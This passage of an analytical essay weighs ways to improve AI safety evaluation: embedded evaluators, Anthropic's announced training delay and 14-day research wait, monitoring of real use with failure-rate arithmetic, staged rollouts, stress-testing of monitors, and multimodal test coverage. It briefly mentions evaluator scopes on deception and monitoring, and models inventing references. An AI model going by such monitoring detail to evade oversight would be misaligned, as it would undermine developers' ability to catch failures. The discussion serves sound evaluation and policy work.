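It seems right to judge both objections by what embedding is meant to achieve. Embedding probably improves evaluators' time and access to information more than anything else on the list, because they no longer have to wait until a week before launch for a checkpoint. However, it is a weak way to stop a bad release. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

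### How much does slowing down help?

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to improve capabilities.

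Delaying pretraining keeps the current models in place for longer, so results about them stay current. The 14-day wait gives evaluators about ten working days to test a model before it helps to build its successor, which fits Hobbhahn's argument. That window is half the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for most evaluations. The pause in releases protects the public most directly, because it lasts until the filters are better rather than until a fixed date.

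The case for slowing down has become stronger if METR is right about the pace of improvement. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If that means twice as many new models, evaluators have to work twice as fast to avoid falling further behind, which they can hardly do with human raters.

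One argument against delaying training is that a delay by one company may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated with a model that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue in the meantime. A company that waits alone may also lose influence to one that tests less.

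Delaying a release also harms users, because it keeps them on a model with faults that the new one may have fixed. Newer models, for example, have largely stopped inventing references. Extra time also helps little if evaluators have no method for using it. Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because reaching one would have required new experiments, and a six-week delay would not have helped unless someone used it to run them.

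However, the figure of two to three days concerns the arrival of dangerous capabilities across the world, so it is a poor argument that the delay doesn't help evaluators. Someone testing the Claude model that a hospital uses today still gets six more weeks before a successor arrives.

### Watching real use

Monitoring after release doesn't have to finish before the next launch, and it works well for rare failures. An assistant that receives a million requests a day handles 30,000 in about 43 minutes, which is enough for a 95% chance that a one-in-10,000 failure has occurred. But that failure affects a real person, and somebody still has to notice it among the other requests. The judge that raised 1,500 false alarms in 10,000 answers would raise about 150,000 a day.

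A gradual release limits the damage. Suppose the company notices the first failure at once and needs 24 hours to restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. At full scale, about 100 more people get the dangerous answer during those 24 hours. If only 1% of requests go to the new version, about one more person does. But the first failure then takes about a day to appear, instead of about 15 minutes.

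Monitors also need testing. OpenAI and METR have run one exercise to stress-test a monitor and have preliminarily agreed on a second exercise. Nobody can monitor downloaded weights this way. Monitoring a voice or camera assistant means keeping, or at least scanning, people's recordings and photos, which some users would reasonably refuse.

### More time or better coverage?

Faster publication, trials that allow the model to be replaced, and slower releases address only speed. They don't help an evaluator choose which combinations of text, images, sound and video to test. More time wouldn't remove the need to choose, because testing all 225 pairings would take almost a year by the earlier estimate. Releases would have to be about four years apart to give a 79% chance of finishing while the model is still the latest.

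Automated scoring helps with combinations if the judge can process all the modalities involved. A text-only judge mostly makes it cheaper to repeat existing tests. The NAVER toolkit's dashboard may be more useful here because it shows tests that nobody has run as blanks. However, the toolkit supported only 54 of the 72 benchmarks in the Qwen3.5-Omni technical report, so the blanks don't show every missing test.

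Targeted tests and monitoring help most, because they can direct effort to the combinations that matter. Suppose the one-in-10,000 failure happens only when a request combines text, a photo and speech. If one request in 15 has that combination, the failure rate among those requests is 15 in 10,000. A thousand tests spread over all requests would have about a 10% chance of finding the failure, but testing only that combination would raise the chance to 78%. Evaluators can look for the right combination in logs of real use, and a developer can help by saying which module has changed.

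Embedded evaluators are in the best position to find out both, but so far they have worked on other questions. The scopes OpenAI describes for its four assessors concern deception, training and monitoring, and none singles out images, sound or video.
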